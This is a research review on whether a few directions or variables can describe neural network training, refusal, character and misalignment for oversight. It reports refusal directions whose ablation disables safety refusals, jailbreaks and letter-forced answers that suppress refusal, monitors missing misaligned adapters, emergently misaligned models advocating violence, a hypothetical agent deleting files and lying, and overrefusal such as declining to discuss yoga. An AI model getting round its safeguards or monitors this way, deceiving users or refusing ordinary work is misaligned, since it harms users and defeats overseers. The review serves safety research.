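Even fewer numbers can describe how small networks change as they learn arithmetic. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) analyses runs in which the networks generalised suddenly, long after memorising their training examples, which is known as grokking. Two to six directions, taken from each run's own training path, were enough to rebuild a final network with at least 95% of the original accuracy. Reaching 99% sometimes took more than 30 directions, mainly because of one task that involved squares. The leading directions captured mechanisms that the tasks shared, while the rest of that task's solution was spread over many minor directions.

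These findings are compatible, because a path can stay close to a plane even when most of each step points out of it, if later steps cancel those movements. But even a random path can appear to have few dimensions. If someone takes a long series of random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the path's three main directions still account for about 83% of its variance. Recovering a working network from a few directions is therefore much better evidence that a few numbers describe training than a high share of variance is. Even then, an overseer would have to check what was lost by leaving out the last few per cent.

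### Stages of training

A different kind of order parameter measures how many ways there are to change a network without making it worse. Take all the settings near the current parameters whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the current loss, and let *V*(ε) be the volume they fill. In the simplest cases, for small tolerances,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter.

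They give two examples with two parameters each. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the good settings form a disc with area πε. Halving the tolerance ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, then λ = 1/4, and the tolerance has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the area. The second loss is flatter near its minimum, so more settings are nearly optimal. λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a good setting each time the tolerance halves. A lower λ therefore means a simpler network, in a sense that has little to do with its number of parameters.

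Nobody can calculate that volume for a large network. Lau and colleagues change the parameters at random while weakly pulling them back toward their starting values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. They checked the method on deep linear networks, where the correct value is known from theory, and applied it to networks with up to 100 million parameters. In image classifiers whose training losses had mostly fallen to zero, the coefficient still differed with the learning rate and batch size, so it can reveal differences that the training loss no longer shows.

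The coefficient comes from *singular learning theory*, which also suggests why learning might go in stages. The theory concerns an idealised learner that weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain *n* examples. Ignoring smaller terms, it prefers the region with the lowest value of

$$F = nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where *L* is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 40. With few examples, the simple solution wins. With more than about 31,000, the extra accuracy outweighs the extra complexity, and the learner switches abruptly to the complicated one. Nothing abrupt happened to the data.

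Real networks don't learn this way, so the theory may not describe them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that it does, using a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and treated each brief plateau in the estimate as the end of a stage. This gave five stages, which they compared with separate measurements of what the model could do.

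| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

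An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer. The heads that form in the third and fourth stages work together. If a text has mentioned Anna Petrov and the model reaches another "Anna", these heads let it look up what followed the first "Anna" and predict "Petrov". Researchers call the heads that form in the fourth stage induction heads.

The match between the plateaus and the new abilities is fairly convincing, because Hoogland and colleagues didn't need to know about the abilities to find the plateaus. They also got similar divisions from runs with different random seeds. But they located the plateaus by smoothing the complete curve and finding where it levelled off. An overseer watching a live run would recognise a plateau only some time after it began, and couldn't tell from the plateau alone which ability was coming.

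More specific measurements might give an earlier warning. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the pattern-copying mechanism had begun to read and write in the same part of the residual stream before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to. But looking for this sign required knowing which mechanism was going to appear.

A second experiment is more relevant to safety. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the third and fourth stages of training, it continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The learning coefficient dropped sharply over the same period. A developer tracking only average performance would have seen steady progress. The drop in the coefficient showed that something had changed, but it took a separate test on unusual inputs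 to show that the change was for the worse.

The drop also fits poorly with the theory, whose standard examples involve a switch from simpler to more complicated solutions. Despite the word "Drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues say future work still has to establish a causal connection. They also expect only large changes, such as learning to use patterns in the input, to produce separate plateaus, so a model could pick up a dangerous habit without producing one.

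Much larger language models go through some of the same early stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had three architectures and learned from two datasets. In all of them, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words or short phrases too closely, and then those of progressively longer phrases.

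Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in how the models treated individual words: how common the word is, how likely it is after the few words before it, and how closely its meaning fits the context. This is a short description of a model with billions of parameters, but it describes how models predict ordinary text, and none of the three quantities measures honesty.

### A theory of average behaviour

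Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They want such a theory partly for safety reasons. They argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate, and that a theory identifying the relevant variables of large models could help people oversee and control them.

One of the best examples is a law about sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the curvature in some direction is *h* and the learning rate is η, each training step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by about 1 − η*h*. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 250, that factor is −1.5, so the parameters overshoot the minimum by more each time. Training is stable only up to a curvature of 2/η, which here is 200. When networks train on the whole dataset at each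 step, their sharpness typically rises to this limit and then stays close to it. A developer can therefore predict the sharpness of a complicated loss landscape from the learning rate alone.

Theory has also had some practical success. Developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a much larger one, provided they scale other settings correctly. But engineers could have found such rules by trial and error or with very simple models. So far, learning mechanics has mostly explained effects people had already observed. Nobody can yet reliably calculate from the data how fast loss will fall as a model grows.

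The bigger limitation for oversight is that Simon and colleagues want the theory to predict average behaviour accurately, not to give guarantees about the worst case. They expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases and consider that an acceptable tradeoff for a simple picture. A hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into a model is a handcrafted case. Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from researchers who study the mechanisms inside trained networks.

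An auditor has to judge a particular network, but learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithms a particular network has learned. Suppose the theory correctly predicted that models trained in a certain way would comply with one in 10,000 harmful requests. The auditor would still need to find out which requests those were and whether the model being audited was typical.

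## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

An auditor judging a particular model can look for a direction that seems to control a behaviour, then remove it and check how the model behaves. Refusal is the best-studied case. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in each model controls whether it refuses. They studied 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

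They found each model's direction by difference in means, using its activations **x** on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

$$\mathbf r=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}}\mathbf x-\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\mathbf x .$$

They repeated this at every layer and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's instruction. They then used separate prompts to choose the candidate direction with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on harmless conversations. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply represent a word that opens many refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot".

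To test whether the direction was necessary, they ablated it at every layer and token and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they mostly complied. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it at one layer while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. When they asked Gemma 7B for three benefits of yoga, it replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

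Ablating the direction had few side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which models often refuse to discuss.

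The direction was not always necessary for refusal, though. On another set of 159 harmful requests, ablation raised Qwen 72B's compliance rate from 8.5% to 78%. Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of the requests after ablation, but with only 4.4% when it also received its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Llama 2 70B seems to have had another way to avoid harmful answers.

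Adding the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, but that doesn't mean a reading along it contains everything relevant to whether the model will refuse. Oversight ultimately needs this stronger kind of sufficiency. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

### Other directions that pass the same tests

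Difference in means gives only one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show whether others would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising for the effects that Arditi and colleagues had tested. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors **b**₁ to **b**ₙ such that every combination

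$$\mathbf r=\lambda_1\mathbf b_1+\dots+\lambda_n\mathbf b_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

would also control refusal. Such combinations form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Two perpendicular directions can both be necessary for refusal. Suppose a toy model's activations have two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Harmful prompts produce the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Ablating either coordinate of (1, 1) reduces the sum to 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 to either coordinate makes the model refuse a harmless prompt. Every direction in the cone between the two also passes both tests, whereas (0.6, −0.8), outside the cone, fails both.

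The toy model's decision still depends on one number, the sum. So refusal could also depend on one number, even if a cone of directions passes the tests.

Cones with more dimensions also work less well. In the Qwen 2.5 family, as a cone's dimension rose, more of its directions had little effect, especially in the smaller models. One possible reason comes from the toy model, which refuses when the sum exceeds 75% of its usual value for harmful prompts. If five coordinates contributed equally, ablating one would leave 80%, and the model would still refuse.

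Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms. They first showed that ablating one direction in the early layers can change how strongly later layers express another, even when the two are perpendicular. They then searched for directions where ablating one doesn't change the expression of the others at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together disabled refusal more effectively than ablating the difference-in-means direction. These mechanisms might still feed into a single decision later.

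Measuring what safety training changes in a model gives a similar result. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They compared its activations before and after training and split the change into perpendicular directions. When they trained it on examples of refusals, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers, but more directions contributed around the 20th layer.

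The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers. Smaller ones seemed to track features of the jailbreaks. One responded to words like "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and counted slightly against refusal in a later layer on a sample prompt. Pan and colleagues also found directions that predicted refusal about as well as the usual refusal direction but were almost perpendicular to it. They conclude that the usual direction is a mixture of several features. Their method could miss features the model had before safety training, such as an existing ability to recognise toxic content.

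### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the models refused with harmless prompts that they answered. In that comparison, a signal that the request is harmful cannot be distinguished from a signal that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two signals by adding harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

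Zhao and colleagues found that when a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. By the last token of the whole prompt, after the tokens that close the user's turn, its activations instead resembled those for other accepted requests. The model apparently detects harm at the first position and determines its response by the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

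Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

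This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The refusal direction's effect is less clear, because "No" is itself a typical refusal word. In the discussion of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that a real refusal would be declining to answer the question at all. The person who replied conceded that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words it associates with refusing.

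*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for a different kind of refusal, in which a small model responds that it can't answer a question. A probe for these refusals mostly detected that the model was about to use a typical opening phrase. It did not seem to detect any general representation of what information the model had.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain how jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues found that adding one meaningless string of text to harmful requests reduced Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Earlier researchers had found a representation of harm that survived such strings. Both results make sense if there are two signals and the string suppresses only one. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal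 while the harmfulness signal stays high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

The two signals can also separate in some languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that probes could still detect harmful requests in many languages in which the models often failed to refuse them. For some of the languages with the least training data, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers.

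### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, two concerned the model's limits, two concerned unclear requests, and the last was harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 32 prompts of each type per direction.

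In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another (0.5 means an angle of 60°), and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet they had nearly the same effect on refusal. In the molecular simulation described earlier, by contrast, a coordinate only 3° off failed the committor test.

Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The figures below are the percentages of each group the model refused after they added each direction, with the harmless prompts second.

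| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Apart from the direction for incomplete requests, which did almost nothing in Qwen, the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. None of them made the models much better at telling the two groups apart.

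Some of this similarity is expected, because any two pushes strong enough to produce refusal every time will look alike. Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off at lower strengths, where the results are more informative. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, though the directions from non-safety categories took effect a little more gradually.

The wording did differ. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it was an AI, while the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

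Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, or that treated them as human. In a second test, on a shared pool of prompts, ablating the general safety direction reversed only 2–14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect in the first test. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70–87%.

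A shared component could explain much of this. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a common vector **c** and a vector specific to that category, and all these vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one moves the activations equally far along **c**, so both cause refusal. But ablating one category's direction during a refusal in another category removes only half of **c**, which may not be enough to stop the refusal. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks each category-specific vector to an eleventh of its length but keeps **c** at full length, and ablating that average removes **c** completely.

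Joad and colleagues found a similar structure using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as sums of a few components from a large learned set. A small core of components was active in many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers in response to requests for professional advice.

The cosine similarities are weak evidence for a common core, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by comparison with the same harmless prompts. If the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would be 60° apart, with a similarity of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refused prompt had nothing in common except being unlike the harmless ones.

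Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by matching each prompt with its own counterpart. For example, they compared an ambiguous question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out with one that specified the 2006 film. They computed directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety in Qwen3-4B, a small model. At the layers where each direction worked best, the similarities between directions were only 0.09 to 0.19.

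Subtracting one direction still affected behaviours tied to the others, but unevenly. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, the model stopped admitting that it didn't recognise a made-up film character and invented an actress who had played her. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to admit missing knowledge but barely affected safety refusals. So at least in this model, some kinds of refusal can change without the others, and a single direction is too simple an explanation for all of them.

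### Dimensions and degrees of freedom

Distinguishing two quantities helps make sense of these results. The *representational dimension* of refusal is the number of independent directions needed to describe how activations differ across kinds of refusal. Its *behavioural degrees of freedom* are the number of independent ways interventions can change the outcomes of interest. The first can be much larger than the second.

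Suppose a small push along one direction raises the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts by 20 percentage points each, and a push along a perpendicular direction raises both by 10. The two directions provide only one degree of freedom, because no combination of these pushes changes one rate without changing the other. This is like the earlier control problem, where one variable was always twice another, so no input could set them separately.

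Now suppose the first push raises refusals of harmless prompts by only 5 points. Adding the first push and subtracting half of the second then raises refusals of harmful prompts by 20 − 5 = 15 points and leaves refusals of harmless prompts unchanged (5 − 5 = 0). The overseer now has two degrees of freedom and can make the model safer without making it less useful.

Let *J*ᵢⱼ be the effect of a small push along direction *j* on outcome *i*. The number of degrees of freedom is the rank of the matrix *J*, which can't exceed the number of outcomes. An experimenter who records only whether the model refused can therefore find at most one degree of freedom. Joad and colleagues' result is informative because they measured two rates that could have moved separately but rose together. If they had also scored the style of each refusal, they would have counted more degrees of freedom.

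The count also depends on which directions someone tries. Joad and colleagues used differences in means. Wollschläger and colleagues reported that their optimised directions produced more refusals of harmful prompts than difference-in-means directions did, at the same rate of refusing harmless ones. A better choice of direction can therefore improve the trade-off.

### When the model must answer with a letter

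Developers often use multiple-choice questions to test whether a model has dangerous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of questions from a 3,668-question benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. In multiple-choice form, they answered the questions they usually refused when open-ended about as accurately as the rest.

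The instruction to reply with a single letter caused the drop in refusals. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, adding this instruction to the multiple-choice version lowered the estimated probability of refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

That estimate is the probability that the reply begins with "I", as almost all of Llama's refusals do. A model following the multiple-choice format would also be unlikely to begin with "I", so the estimate alone is weak evidence about what happens inside the model. But the activations changed too. At the layer where the refusal direction was clearest, open-ended questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with that direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

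Epifantsev and colleagues also ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the estimated probability of refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though only a small part of the refusal returned. In Qwen, the difference in activations was weak, and refusal didn't return.

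To test whether a model will refuse dangerous questions, developers therefore need to ask them in open-ended form too. An overseer who relied on the refusal direction would have seen almost nothing unusual while Llama answered questions about hazardous topics.

### What an overseer gains

A reading along the refusal direction mainly predicts something the overseer is about to see anyway. It is available before the first word of the reply, but it can't show that the model ought to refuse. For that, the overseer needs a reading of harmfulness as well. Together, the two readings sort requests into four cases that call for different responses:

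| | Model is about to answer | Model is about to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Request reads as harmful** | Block the answer or ask a person | Let the refusal stand |
| **Request reads as harmless** | Let the answer through | Consider overriding the refusal |

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreak prompts to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Persuasion was an especially favourable case for Latent Guard, and the researchers describe its performance on the other types of jailbreak as comparable or better.

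Detecting how harmful a model judges a request to be may take more than one variable. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The refusal signal is therefore easier to summarise, but it is less useful than the harmfulness signal for deciding whether a model should have refused.

Adding the refusal direction is also a crude way to make a model safer, since it tends to make the model refuse harmless requests too. Training could instead strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this by coupling the harm and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general abilities.

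A safeguard that depends mostly on one direction is easy to monitor but also easy to disable. Anyone who can edit a model's parameters can remove the direction, so the safeguard offers little protection once a developer has released the parameters. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, users can't remove the direction, but they can still try to suppress the signal along it through their prompts.

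Both directions concern the user's request, which may be innocent even when the model misbehaves. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder could delete the wrong files and lie about it without necessarily changing the measurement along either direction.

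## Do a model's character and its misalignment vary along a few directions?

An agent that lies about the files it has deleted may do so because of its character, regardless of what the user asked for. Overseeing character through a few variables requires finding directions for traits such as honesty, flattery and malice. Chen and colleagues introduced a popular way to do this in 2025, which Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method needs only a trait's name and a short description to produce a *persona vector*, a direction for that trait.

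Suppose the trait is sycophancy, or excessive flattery. A capable language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages flattery and one that discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average that model's activations over all the tokens of each answer. The persona vector is the mean for the flattering answers minus the mean for the others. They use the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

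The strength of the trait depends on how far the model is steered along the vector. With a small multiple of the vector for "evil", a model gives slightly less ethical advice but remains largely helpful. At three times that multiple it suggests manipulation and deception, and at five times it is enthusiastically harmful.

To monitor a model, an overseer projects the activations at the last token of the prompt onto the vector. This projection predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so the overseer can flag a change in character before the model starts writing.

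Developers can also use persona vectors to prevent fine-tuning from changing a model's character, by adding the unwanted trait's vector during training. Suppose a model starts with a sycophancy reading of 2, but fitting training examples full of flattery requires a reading of 5. Ordinary training would change the parameters until they raised the reading by 3. If developers instead add enough of the vector to raise it by 3 throughout training, the parameters need to change little to fit the flattery. When developers stop adding the vector, the reading should fall back to about 2. This method protects only against traits for which developers already have a vector.

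Developers can screen training data in a similar way, by comparing each example's activations with the model's usual ones. If an example scores 6 for sycophancy and the model normally scores 2, training on it will probably make the model more sycophantic. Lambert reports that this catches examples that ordinary text filters miss.

Character seems to need several such vectors. Feng and colleagues, whose work Lambert also describes, made one for each end of each of the Big Five personality dimensions used in psychology. Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension pointed in nearly opposite directions, and vectors for different dimensions were nearly perpendicular. For nine of the ten vectors, personality scores changed almost linearly with steering strength. Combining vectors had less even effects. Adding both the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised the extraversion score by 1.13 but the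 openness score by only 0.20.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from whole characters instead of single traits. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, from engineer and tutor to ghost and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and asked each model 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role.

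A judge model filtered out answers that didn't play the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role. Some roles had two vectors, one for answers that played the role fully and one for answers in which the model still called itself an AI. This gave each model between 377 and 463 vectors.

Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions, called components, along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors.

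The leading component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as evaluators and consultants. It was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions in any two. The other components were much less similar, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with Qwen's or Llama's.

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant. This default character is almost at the sober end of the leading component, but nearer the middle of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation for default answers minus the average for answers in which the model fully played a role. In the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component.

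Much of this structure probably comes from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Gemma's base version, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, had nearly identical components, though Lu and colleagues computed them on answers that the finished model had written. They also steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had the models complete "My job is to". With steering, the models described supportive professions, such as therapy or consulting, more often and a religious purpose less often.

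### Two measures of variance

The 70% figure is for differences between averages. When Lu and colleagues examined 18,777 individual answers from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations.

Both figures can be true because averaging removes most of the variance due to subject matter. Suppose character contributes a variance of 1 to the activations for an answer and subject matter contributes 9. Character then explains 10% of the variance among individual answers. Averaging 1,200 answers from the same character on unrelated subjects shrinks the contribution of subject matter to 9/1,200, or 0.0075, so character explains over 99% of the variance among the averages.

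The small number of components suggests that an overseer could tell which sort of character a model is playing from a handful of readings, or at most a couple of dozen. But in ordinary use those readings leave out at least two-thirds of the variation. Lu and colleagues think the omitted variation is probably related to the content and syntax of the answer. For example, a recipe for bread and a recipe for explosives could have the same persona readings if the model wrote both in the same patient tone.

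The number of components also depends on the choice of roles. If 200 of the 275 roles had been kinds of pirate, piracy would probably have dominated the leading components.

### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues tested how character changes over a conversation by having other language models play the user for up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but they drifted well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness.

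The model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, and to carry over little from turn to turn. The content of the latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous answer. The slow change that an overseer might hope to track may be in the conversation itself, as users disclose more or press the model harder about its own nature, partly in response to its earlier replies.

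Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm. They put each model into one of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The model's position on the axis during its first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies to the harmful request, so it explained about 15–27% of the variance.

Harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant end. Further away, how often they occurred depended a lot on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave harmful replies more often. So in these tests, a reading far from the Assistant end showed only that the model was playing some other character, which might be harmless.

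### Activation capping

A developer can stop the drift by limiting how far the activations may move from the Assistant. Let **v** be the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest projection the developer will allow. *Activation capping* replaces the activations **h** as follows:

$$\mathbf h \leftarrow \mathbf h-\mathbf v\,\min(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v-\tau,\;0).$$

If the projection **h** · **v** is at least τ, the minimum is zero and **h** doesn't change. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of **v** to bring the projection up to τ. For example, if **v** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), **h** = (1, 1, 5) and τ = 3, the projection is 1.4, so the formula adds 1.6**v**. The result is (1.96, 2.28, 5), whose projection is 3.

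Capping a single layer had little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each network. Lu and colleagues set τ to the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for default answers. The cap must therefore alter many ordinary answers too, so it is important to test how it affects the models' abilities.

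The harm test used 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved scores.

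At those starting rates, a 60% reduction would still leave between 26% and 35% of the prompts working. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit, though they checked the settings on separate conversations. In one of these, a simulated user in distress wanted to talk only to Llama. The uncapped model's reply welcomed this and offered to be the user's only connection, while the capped model's reply warned that isolation was unhealthy.

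### A direction for misalignment

Capping keeps a model close to its usual character, but fine-tuning can change that character. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity, in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

Many kinds of bad training data have this effect, and they seem to produce a similar change inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that different fine-tunes converge on the same direction for general misalignment.

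The team's earlier experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show that such a direction can transfer from one copy of a model to another. The team fine-tuned copies on bad medical advice and computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and good answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Removing it from a medical fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%, and removing it from a copy fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports reduced them from 20.2% to 4.5%.

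Another of the team's experiments makes misalignment look less like a single variable. The team trained the smallest possible *adapter*, a set of extra parameters that leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. This adapter computes one number from the activations, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, so it acts as a steering vector of varying strength. The adapter caused emergent misalignment, but its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random directions in a space of that size (about 5,000 dimensions) typically have a similarity of around 0.01.

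The two vectors may share a small component that matters. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, so the vector caused some of the misalignment through that direction but most of it in another way. Later layers may also turn both vectors into similar changes. Steering with each vector separately produced changes later in the network whose similarity reached 0.42. In the toy model of refusal, either of two perpendicular coordinates could trigger a refusal because the model added them together, and these two vectors could both produce misalignment in a similar way.

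An overseer who checks whether an adapter's vector points along the known misalignment direction could therefore miss an adapter that makes the model misaligned. Reading the activations in later layers might work better, since the adapters' effects are more alike there.

The team also computed separate directions for sexist, medical and financial misalignment. Steering along the sexist direction could make every misaligned answer sexist. This doesn't prove that sexist misalignment has its own direction, because all three directions had similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one, and each could be the general direction plus a direction for the topic.

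### Why narrow training has broad effects

Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior, by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. Without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned, and this general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbation. Experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey, so intuition is not a reliable guide to which solution a model will learn.

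In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a run that fitted risky financial advice equally well but stayed better aligned in general. With more than 200 test questions, no run scored more than about 5 points out of 100 better on alignment than another with a higher training loss. The test covered only one dataset and one model, but the result fits the idea that training strongly favours the general solution.

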